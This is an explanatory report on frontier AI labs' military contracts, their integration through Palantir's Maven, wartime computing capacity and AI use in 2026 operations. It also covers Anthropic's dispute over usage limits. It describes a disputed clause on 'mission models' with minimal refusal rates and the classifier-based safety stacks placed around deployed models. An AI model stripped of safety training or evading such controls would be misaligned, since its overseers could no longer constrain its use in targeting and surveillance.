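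In May 2025 Meta and Anduril announced that they would "design, build, and field" headsets together. They said private capital had funded the work, without taxpayer money, according to ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025). Fortune's *Anduril and Meta let bygones be bygones* (2025) described their first planned products, named EagleEye, as helmets and headsets that help soldiers control drones and detect enemies by their heat.

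Meta has mainly contributed consumer hardware. The glasses in Anduril's first prototype came out of its partnerships with Meta and the eyewear brand Oakley. Anduril holds the Army contract and built the bar of night-vision sensors that folds down over the glasses. Fortune suggested that the deal would also put Meta in a better position to sell its Llama models to the military, but that hasn't been the focus so far. Quay Barnett, the Anduril executive in charge, said in August 2026 that frontier models worn on the body could do much more than the program originally planned for, which suggests that they were still an extra.

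That month Barnett also told reporters that Anduril had "already delivered" its first systems, numbering in the low hundreds, and that Army Rangers had tested them in the field near Seattle. The company then clarified that it still owned the headsets and had lent them for testing, and that the formal delivery would be 170 prototypes of a redesigned version, according to DefenseScoop. Testing of those prototypes should start in early 2027, and the Army might choose a winner and order production in fiscal year 2028. Barnett said the first design was not the right one for night use.

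In a war the Army could presumably skip some of these steps, and Anduril says it already has the factory capacity to build thousands of headsets. But soldiers would get a device whose design was still changing. The partnership also has little to do with Meta as an AI lab, since a rush order for headsets would use Anduril's factories but not the chips Meta uses for training.

### How the routes would work in a war

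Only the Palantir route has brought a frontier lab's model into heavy operational use, so it is the best guide to what an integrator could do in an emergency. If a war began and a regional command wanted five times as many analysts working with a model that Palantir already hosts, Palantir could open the accounts in a day. The analysts know the software, the Army can order more of it under an existing contract, and the environment needs no new accreditation because it hasn't changed. Without an integrator, each of those steps could take months.

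If 10,000 requests a day become 50,000, the cloud company needs roughly five times the chip time inside the accredited environment. Palantir's software can't add that capacity, so an integrator's speed helps little once the chips are fully used. Before the military could use a newly released model, the lab would have to hand it over and the military would have to approve it as a service, though inside an environment that its security officials already know.

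The lab would learn little about what happened to its model on a classified network behind another company's software. When Anthropic had concerns about Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026, it reportedly raised them with Palantir, according to Metz. People usually discuss this as a problem of ethics and oversight, but it also makes the model harder to improve, because engineers improve a model by studying where it fails. If the failures are secret, the integrator has to notice them, describe them in terms it may share, and pass them back to the lab. That is slow when speed matters most, unless the lab has its own cleared staff on site.

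Relying on an integrator can also tie the military to one model, even though Palantir's software lets application developers choose which model to use. Sankar said that replacing Claude had "no operational impact" and that the Pentagon now had models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Stan. But Palantir profits from customers' belief that switching is easy. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic at the end of February 2026, it allowed itself up to six months to switch. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that officials expected to finish by the following month, even though the effort had been fast-tracked.

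Sankar's claim and the long timetable are compatible, since the military could keep using Claude while others prepared its replacements. A sudden loss would be more disruptive, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, and teams have to retest their tools before they trust them with targets or intelligence. A military that kept two or three models running in the same software in peacetime would avoid most of this disruption, and by late 2026 the Pentagon seems to have been moving that way.

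Getting several models through one integrator still leaves the military dependent on that integrator. Palantir is far more committed to defense than the company that dropped Google's Maven algorithms after Apple bought it, and a similar exit by Palantir is hard to imagine. But a fault in Palantir's software or a dispute over its prices would affect every lab's model on the platform at once. Access through Ask Sage or directly through a cloud company is therefore a useful backup, even if those routes have less data and fewer trained users.

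An integrator does much less to prepare a lab for wartime work, because its contract gives the military more access to a finished model but none of the lab's chips or engineers. Working through an integrator may even leave a lab less prepared, because Palantir's engineers, rather than the lab's, gain the clearances and learn what commanders need. OpenAI decided in 2026 to keep its own cleared employees involved in its Pentagon deployment, which takes more effort to set up but would leave the lab with some people who could start on military work in the first week of a war.

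## What do the Pentagon contracts commit the labs to?

Since the summer of 2025, four frontier labs have had direct agreements with the Pentagon to build prototypes, share information and advise the military. The Pentagon has put little money behind this work. Nothing in the public text of the agreements reserves computing power for a war or obliges a lab to supply staff on demand. Palantir's contracts also give the Pentagon no claim on a lab's chips or engineers.

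### Ceilings and spending

OpenAI signed first. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million prototype agreement with OpenAI's public-sector subsidiary. A Pentagon official said the next day that partnerships with other labs would follow "in the coming weeks", according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists agreements of the same value with Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. xAI apparently signed through AIQ Phase, since the Pentagon's CDAO named xAI as a winner that same day. The Intercept dates all four agreements to July, which is a month late for OpenAI.

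The $200 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under each agreement as written. At signing, it legally committed, or "obligated", only $1,999,998 to each lab, or about $8 million of a possible $800 million across all four.

There is little sign of the rest of the money. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page on a site that tracks government contracts, shows that total obligations under OpenAI's agreement had risen by one dollar as of March 31, 2026, a month after OpenAI signed up for classified work. The records for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase also show about $2 million each, though those for Google and Anthropic are from August 2025 and may be out of date.

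When OpenAI won its award, Breaking Defense contrasted it with the Pentagon's usual big technology contracts, which spread a huge maximum value over many years and guarantee only a small part of it. OpenAI's project was supposed to finish in about a year, by July 2026, but the Pentagon has since extended the agreement to June 2027. With 1 percent of the maximum committed, the agreement now looks much like those usual contracts.

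Public records probably miss some of the money. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that prototype agreements don't appear on USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending site, and that the government has been moving its other contract data to a site that requires an account. The contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare command, was worth $3.5 million and covered "AI platform training." Almost nobody had reported it, although it was about 75 percent larger than the sum obligated under the $200 million deal. Poulson also found that a security researcher had inserted fake one-dollar subawards to OpenAI into official databases. Payments that reach a lab through Palantir or a cloud company would also be hard to find. The $2 million per lab is therefore best treated as a minimum.

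Even the full $200 million ceiling would be small for these companies. Breaking Defense calculated that it was 2 percent of the annual revenue OpenAI was claiming in June 2025. A customer that size has little commercial power over how a lab divides its chips.

### What the labs agreed to deliver

The best evidence on the terms comes from more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026. It sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government heavily redacted many of the papers, which cover the original agreements with all four labs and some later amendments.

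Under the agreements, each lab builds prototypes meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The contract wording is broad enough to also cover the more modest use that a Pentagon official described to Breaking Defense in 2025, AI agents that take over mundane tasks.

All four agreements provide for the Pentagon and the labs to share information with each other. The Pentagon can give the labs test questions drawn from military work, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The labs give access to their best models, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and brief officials on how their models perform and what later ones may be able to do. Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI. Some of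 these briefings take place in classified settings.

The test questions may be the most useful part. Suppose a model on a classified network keeps misreading abbreviations in supply reports. If the Pentagon writes 500 sample reports with correct answers, the lab's researchers can measure the problem and fix it in the next version without seeing the classified reports. A lab that has done this several times in peacetime would need less time to adapt a model in wartime.

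The labs must also give the Pentagon forecasts of the risks that coming models could bring, and hold "tabletop exercises" in which engineers and policy experts talk through a simulated crisis with officials. The contracts' stated reason is that labs can see new technology coming early and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf objected, telling The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. She considers it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the dangers of their own products. The conflict is real, but nobody outside a lab knows as much about its unreleased models. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to want the forecasts, as long as it also pays someone independent to check them.

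The contracts also call for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for problems in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. This deliverable would use a lab's research staff and chips more directly. It would take researchers' time from other work, which is conversion on a very small scale. The released text doesn't specify how many people or how much computing time the work would take, and $2 million wouldn't pay for much of either.

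Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first to spell out how closely the labs and the Pentagon work together. She thinks they cast doubt on the limits that OpenAI and Anthropic have said they place on autonomous weapons. The released pages support her first point, but they are weaker evidence about weapons because "autonomous systems" can mean armed drones, software agents or unarmed vehicles. In June 2025, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all work under the agreement had to follow the company's usage policy, which then prohibited developing or using weapons.

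Only Google's offer is known to have included chips. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that Google would give the Pentagon access to its Tensor Processing Units, AI chips that Google designs, to train models. Google routinely rents these chips to cloud customers, so this is an ordinary sale. Google did not say how many chips the Pentagon could use or whether military jobs would get priority over other customers' jobs.

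The Pentagon later added further deliverables to the agreements. The government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The amendments also led to the dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to supply "mission models" that rarely refuse a request. The disputed phrase is in an updated contract labelled P00003, under a deliverable for testing and refining such models on national security problems. OpenAI accepted this version in a separate document that both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

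OpenAI says that this was a draft and that the Pentagon removed the phrase before anyone signed. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company "has never agreed" to such language.

The Pentagon's account changed several times. Its lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Under Secretary Emil Michael, suggested that it might be a draft, said he wasn't sure, promised a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that it "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked as a draft.

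OpenAI's denial covers every version of the contract, while the Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase is not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if both sides had signed the wording on February 6 and replaced it later that month. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. Officials may well have mixed up drafts in a release this large. The signed P00003 would settle the matter.

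OpenAI's other statements fit either account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on February 27 that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). OpenAI also says it doesn't supply models without safety training. But a model with safety training could still refuse far less often than the public ChatGPT, particularly if separate software screens its requests and answers.

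The heading may matter more for a wartime shift than the disputed phrase. The heading appears in both versions, so OpenAI seems to have taken on testing and refining special military models before any emergency required it.

### OpenAI's classified agreement and the March changes

On February 27, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their 2025 prototype agreement to let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks, so they didn't have to start a new contract. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed".

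OpenAI has published some of its contract's clauses. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety procedures. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval under the same rules. Handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with surveillance law.

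OpenAI's public summary promises "no use" of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract clause is narrower and applies only where another rule already requires human control. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Warren asked how officials decide what is appropriate. To keep the broader promise, OpenAI relies mainly on hosting its models only in the cloud, since it thinks a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself.

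OpenAI's duties under the deal are fairly light. It runs and updates a "safety stack" of technical and human controls around the model, including classifiers, which are smaller programs that flag forbidden uses. It also supplies security-cleared engineers to work with the military. Altman told staff that OpenAI would decide which models to deploy and where. If that is right, the Pentagon could not demand an unreleased model under this contract. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

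The published clauses drew heavy criticism over surveillance, and within days OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to add to them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on March 3 that they had not yet signed the new language. It prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data the government buys commercially. The earlier clause had ruled out only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. OpenAI said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service.

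The March language covers only intentional surveillance, and Warren asked whether the companies' contracts would still allow "incidental" surveillance, where the military picks up Americans' data without targeting them. OpenAI's statement about intelligence agencies was also narrower than it might seem. Poulson noted that OpenAI had an active contract with Cyber Command when it made the statement. Cyber Command is separate from the NSA, but one officer has traditionally led both.

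Along with the changes, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon would set up a working group of frontier labs, cloud companies and military officials. OpenAI said the group would discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. It did not list planning for a surge in demand, though the group would be a natural place to do it.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first release that morning named seven companies and that Oracle joined later that day.

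The Pentagon called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", though not all of them train leading models. SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI and Google do. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mostly because they run clouds, and Nvidia because it designs the chips. Warren wrote in July that Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model to the public. In an emergency, the cloud companies may be more valuable than the others, because they have approved buildings and can host anyone's model.

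The agreements allow "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7. DISA's public scale stops at Level 6, so Level 7 presumably covers more highly classified systems. But *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that both levels go only up to Secret.

According to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the companies "will provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both levels. This is the only sentence in the announcement that obliges them to do anything. "Resources" could mean any mix of engineers, equipment and money, and the Pentagon didn't specify an amount or a deadline. Most likely, each company pays for part of the work of getting its own product running on classified networks. That would take some staff time during set-up, but it wouldn't commit the company to provide more in a war.

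Press reports give more detail about Google's terms. Its contract gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). More than 600 employees had written to Sundar Pichai beforehand, asking him to refuse classified work because the company's AI might be used for "inhumane or extremely harmful" ends. Google answered that it supports the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

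In a war, the clause would stop Google from blocking a particular lawful operation because it disliked the target. Like "any lawful use" language, it gives the Pentagon no right to extra chips or engineers. It isn't clear whether Google could leave the contract altogether.

Outsiders can't tell whether the other companies accepted the same clause. Two months after the announcement, Senator Warren, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, complained that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public almost no details. She asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20. She also asked whether the terms were identical, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and how they compared with the deal xAI had made that month.

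### From signature to use

Signing an agreement with a lab doesn't immediately give military users access to its model. The delay can be measured on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models, because the dates are public and all four labs with prototype agreements were supposed to be on it. The Pentagon launched the portal in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was available at once, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had stopped the plan to add Claude.

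| Model | Prototype agreement announced | Available on GenAI.mil | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | July 14, 2025 | December 2025 | About 5 months |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | June 16, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 14½ months |
| Grok (xAI) | July 14, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 13½ months |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 14, 2025 | Not added by August 31, 2026 | None to measure |

OpenAI signed four weeks before Google but reached the portal almost nine months after Google did. All of this was for unclassified work. The portal versions of the models are approved at Impact Level 5, and the Pentagon presents its edition of ChatGPT as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Some planned features were not yet available.

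The same work would probably take less time in an emergency than these figures suggest. The 2025 agreements were for prototypes, and the portal didn't exist when the labs signed them. ChatGPT and Grok reached it nearly nine months after its launch. Nobody has explained how much of that time went to security approval, adapting the products, negotiating terms or waiting for attention. In a war, officials would presumably prioritize the work.

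Even so, a second company's model didn't reach the portal until almost eight months after Hegseth's January order for new models within 30 days. The 30-day target suits updates to an already installed model better, so it may prove more realistic now that three companies are on the system. An official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". If eight months is wartime speed, a model that isn't yet on a military system when a war starts may be unavailable for much of the war.

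Many people use the portal, but on average they use it lightly. The Pentagon counted more than 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first five months. If that means 20 million to 90 million prompts, users averaged roughly one to three each per week. Use could therefore grow several times over without new accounts, and the contracts would then need to provide more computing time.

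### No visible wartime clause

A useful surge clause would have to state how much computing the lab must provide, at what security level, how soon and at what price. For example, it might require the company to make 5,000 chips available for Secret work within ten days of notice, for up to six months. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet sets out airlines' obligations in roughly this way.

No contract text that the government or the labs have made public contains such a clause. Nor does any of it reserve compute for military use, set a schedule for wartime expansion, or assign a priority rating under the Defense Production Act, which would put the Pentagon's order first. None of these terms appears in the official notices, the procurement records, the passages The Intercept has reported, OpenAI's published clauses or the announcement of May 1.

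The contracts could still contain a hidden clause reserving compute for the Pentagon. The government has blacked out the later deliverables, and The Intercept was still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified agreements when it published. But the sums make a large reservation unlikely, since keeping thousands of chips free for the Pentagon would cost far more than $2 million. OpenAI's letter urging the government to secure compute in advance also suggests that its own contract doesn't do so, because the company would otherwise have had less reason to send it.

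The agreements might be more useful for signing something new quickly. In the 24 days from February 6 to March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on an expanded list of deliverables, extended the deal to classified networks and settled new surveillance terms. On paper, the Pentagon can also spend about $198 million more under each agreement before reaching its ceiling. HigherGov lists the awards to OpenAI, Google and AIQ Phase as competitively awarded, so successful prototypes could lead to production contracts without another competition. If a war began and a lab was willing, it and the Pentagon could probably add a surge clause within a week or two.

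The Pentagon could extend a lab's work under these contracts only if the lab agreed. Anthropic had the same kind of prototype agreement as the other labs, with the same ceiling, and it refused to sign the amendment that would have extended its work to classified networks on the Pentagon's terms.

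## What did the fighting of 2026 take from the labs?

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and began bombing Iran on February 28. These operations were the first combat tests of the labs' military ties. There is no public evidence that any lab took chips or people off other work to support them. Military use of the models grew greatly, but it most likely ran on machines that cloud companies had already set aside for classified customers.

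### The raid in Venezuela

The evidence for Claude's part in the Maduro raid comes from unnamed people who told the Wall Street Journal that the military had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Reuters' *US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Anthropic would not say whether Claude had played a part in any specific operation, Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* reported.

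Nobody has publicly established what Claude did in the Maduro raid. A summary of the Journal's reporting, Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), mentions AI-enabled targeting that helped US forces bomb several sites in Caracas, but it doesn't attribute the targeting to Claude. CSIS could not name the Palantir system involved. Claude probably had some role, but whatever it was, planning a single raid would have taken very little computing.

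### Claude and Grok in the war with Iran

The evidence about Iran is better because officials talked openly about Palantir's Maven Smart System. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. According to CSIS, the first-day figure was ten times what was possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, explained Maven's role at a Palantir conference in March. The system combined intelligence into one picture, identified the unit best placed to hit a target, and proposed how to attack it (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

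Military officials were less open about whose models they used. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, said only that advanced AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. His spokesman confirmed the use of "a variety of AI tools" but would not name them or their makers, according to a Bloomberg story carried by Jewish World Review.

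The evidence that the military used Claude in Iran also comes mostly from unnamed sources, though several news organisations found them. Two people familiar with the technology told Metz that the military was using Anthropic's models in the war. The Intercept cited a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for purposes including "target identification". Manson and Chang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that Maven used Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest". The Soufan Center (2026) noted that Central Command used Claude in the opening strikes just hours after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a ban on Anthropic.

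It is less clear how much of the targeting Claude did. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven with Claude inside it suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude did not recommend targets itself. On this account, Claude was an add-on that mainly helped Maven's other parts work together and made them easier to use. The parts that combine data and assess bomb damage are older than any large language model.

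These accounts may describe the same process. Suppose an officer asks for a list of the missile batteries near a port, with the most dangerous first. Older software has already found the batteries in satellite images and stored their positions. Claude turns the request into a search, collects the results and ranks them. A reporter could fairly call that target identification, even though Claude never looked at an image. According to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If so, Claude was much more than a convenience, but nobody has published the measurements behind those figures.

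The government later gave xAI's Grok some credit. In a sworn statement in June, Stanley said that the military ran a government version of Grok inside Maven, and that Maven "workflows" had enabled US forces to use 2,000 munitions in 96 hours. Middle East Eye's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2,000 munitions during Iran war* (2026) reported that he gave no dates. A week into the war, Metz had written that xAI's models were not yet in use on classified systems. Grok may have arrived later in the campaign, or Stanley may have been describing what Maven as a whole achieved. He made the statement to support xAI in a lawsuit over its power supply, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

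The labs seem to have known little about any of this. On the first day of the war, a US missile hit a school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, what part Claude had played, he said "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said the use hadn't broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He could hardly be sure of that without knowing what the use was. In a preliminary assessment, Central Command blamed intelligence maps that still showed the school as part of a military base, and officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to Klare.

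Amodei's answer is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic had been converted to wartime work. If its engineers had been running the targeting work on its own chips, he would probably have known more about it as chief executive. But a few cleared employees could have been helping without being allowed to tell him the details.

### Twenty billion tokens a day

During the war, the military's daily use of language models through Maven peaked at about 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to a Pentagon spokesperson cited in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use rose 4,425 percent from one month to the next, to about 45 times its earlier level. By a broader measure that the spokesperson didn't define, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent and unclassified use 38 percent. The gap suggests that use of the language models grew far more than use of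 the rest of Maven.

Twenty billion tokens in a day is a lot for one military system, but not for a frontier lab. Breaking Defense estimates that a heavy individual user, such as a programmer, can use 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak was equivalent to about 80,000 such users. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for its strongest models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At those prices the peak day would have cost between $160,000 and $800,000, probably nearer the lower end, since an analyst's request typically has the model read long documents and write a short answer.

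In June 2025, OpenAI claimed revenue of about $10 billion a year, or some $27 million a day. Military usage on the busiest day of the war would have come to at most 3 percent of that daily figure. This is a rough guide to the chips involved, because the military was using earlier models, secure hosting costs more, and some of the tokens may have gone through other companies' models. But the comparison would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the war to look like a serious burden on a large lab.

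### Looking for a diversion

If a lab had given up chips or staff to the war, there would probably be some public trace, such as customers losing service, engineers appearing at military commands or a new model arriving late. Some of these things happened in 2026, but the reported causes were different.

The chip shortage was worst on the government's side. The New York Times reported in May that the Pentagon and the spy agencies had not budgeted enough in earlier years for buildings that could house the newest chips. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips need a lot of electricity and special liquid cooling. Without these chips, agencies such as the CIA could not test or use the latest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. The White House approved a $9 billion request, which Congress still had to fund, and was moving $800 million from other budgets to buy capacity sooner, according to The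 Philadelphia Inquirer's version of the Times report, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026).

There is no report that any agency borrowed a lab's own chips to cover the gap. The agencies may still have wanted those chips badly but had no quick way to use them for classified work. The White House instead let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, keep using Anthropic's new model Mythos despite the ban. Mythos works best on the newest chips but can run on the previous generation. Axios had reported in April that the government's need for cybersecurity seemed to be outweighing its quarrel with Anthropic.

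Stanley said in May that his biggest fear was whether the Pentagon could "keep up" with future demand for computing. There is no public account of Maven turning users away during the war, but the Pentagon hasn't explained how it handled 45 times as many tokens. Its cloud suppliers may have had spare chips in their secure buildings, or moved chips there from other classified work. That move could have hurt another agency without taking chips from the labs.

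Anthropic's paying customers also faced Claude outages in the spring, and the company sometimes rationed use at peak hours. The Times attributed the trouble to soaring demand across the industry. Diverting capacity to the military might look the same from outside, but it is a less likely cause because the military's use was small by commercial standards and the classified part ran on physically separate machines.

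There is less evidence about staff. Under OpenAI's contract of February 27, signed the day before the war began, company engineers can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. There is no public report of one going to Central Command. OpenAI's models weren't yet in use on classified systems in early March, so its engineers would have had little to work on there at first.

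Replacing Claude probably gave engineers more work. According to Vincent, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters in September that about 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other models, and that Maven had finished switching months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. People at OpenAI, xAI and Palantir presumably spent time on the switch that they could have spent elsewhere, which would be a small shift of staff to military work. But the dispute with Anthropic caused the switch, which would have been necessary even without a war.

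Anthropic delayed some releases. In April it gave Mythos to only a small group of government agencies, banks and other firms, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. TechSpot reported that, after a shutdown over security concerns, Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, a version with stronger safeguards, under an agreement with the administration in June. Neither account attributes the delays to a lack of chips or to the fighting.

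By November there was no sign that the war had slowed the labs. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed within days. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) placed the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 gave Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI had found in September that the record had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the November score was above that trend.

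The index could only have shown a very large diversion, though. If a lab had lent the military 5 percent of its chips for all 38 days of the air campaign, it would have lost about half a percent of its computing for the year. That loss would have been too small to detect in a benchmark score, especially as new chips were arriving all the time.

Cleared staff can't talk about their work, so a lab could have moved a few hundred chips or a few dozen engineers without anyone outside finding out. It would have been much harder to hide the loss of a tenth of its chips for several months, because customers and the lab's own researchers would have noticed. A large diversion therefore probably didn't happen, but the public record doesn't show whether there was a small one.

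### Would a war with China be different?

The Pentagon may not have needed to take anything from the labs in 2026. It already had a model installed in software that its planners knew, and they used it more. Tools like Maven also let fewer people do the same work. According to CSIS, an Army corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the best targeting team of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The corps did this with finished software, without a lab's researchers working alongside it.

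More chips might not have helped much in Iran. Defense One argues that the school strike happened because Maven produced targets faster than people could check them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once directed Project Maven, similarly worries that officers will use the time AI saves to make more decisions instead of better ones. If human checking was the limit on good targeting, extra computing would have added to the backlog of unchecked targets.

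The other reading is that the Iran war was too short and limited to test the labs. The United States chose the day it began, so planners could prepare many targets beforehand. The main air campaign lasted 38 days, too little time to build a classified data centre. The war shows that existing channels can handle a burst of air strikes, but not how they would cope with a year of fighting against a country that also has advanced AI.

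In a long war with China, the United States could use models in ways it barely tested in the Iran war. The military might run thousands of copies of a model day and night to find flaws in Chinese computer systems, and thousands more to repair American ones before China attacked them. Intelligence agencies would have far more intercepted messages to translate and compare. Arms makers might use models to redesign parts they could no longer buy, or to find ways to build missiles faster. Much of the repair and factory work would be unclassified, so the need for secure buildings would be less of a barrier to turning the labs to wartime work than it was in the Iran war.

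If use rose 45-fold again from the Iran peak, it would reach about 900 billion tokens a day. At Anthropic's November prices, that would cost between $7 million and $36 million a day, or between a quarter of OpenAI's mid-2025 daily revenue and rather more than all of it. There is no particular reason to expect exactly that rise, but it would be no steeper than the one the Pentagon reported in 2026. At that level, a lab might well have to choose between the military and its other users.

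Stanley, the Pentagon official, said in his June statement that an armed conflict would probably bring an immediate and substantial rise in demand for the government version of Grok. He presented Colossus 2, the Tennessee data centre where xAI trains its models, as a source of extra capacity in a crisis. His statement is the closest an official has come in public to describing how a lab would be converted to wartime work, but there is no sign that the military used Colossus 2 this way during the Iran war.

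Stanley was trying to keep that data centre running. The NAACP, a civil rights group, had sued xAI for powering it with gas turbines that lacked permits, and the government wanted the court to dismiss the case. The suit threatened the power supply for AI work that supports military operations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The government also argued that delaying Grok's development and training would directly threaten national security, Latitude Media reported. But in a long war, giving military users much of Colossus 2 could also delay the next Grok, because xAI would have fewer chips left to train it.

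## What happened when a lab refused the Pentagon's terms?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and the government banned the company's products. The Pentagon then needed about seven months to move its classified work to other labs' models. No other frontier lab is known to have refused the military while it was relying on the lab's model. The dispute is therefore the best available evidence on how much one supplier's refusal matters and how quickly the armed forces can replace a model.

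### Two limits

Anthropic and the Pentagon had good relations until late 2025, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the dispute. Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Its terms for the Pentagon's partners were looser than its public ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met and launch the strike.

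In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December 4 to March 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses.

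Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it considered Claude not yet reliable enough for the job, and Amodei argued that a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. An agency might lawfully buy location records on a million people but have nobody to read them. A model could read them all and write a profile of each person, which Congress probably never considered when it wrote the rules. Amodei said Anthropic was drawing on its knowledge of how its models fail, not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it could not accept the limits.

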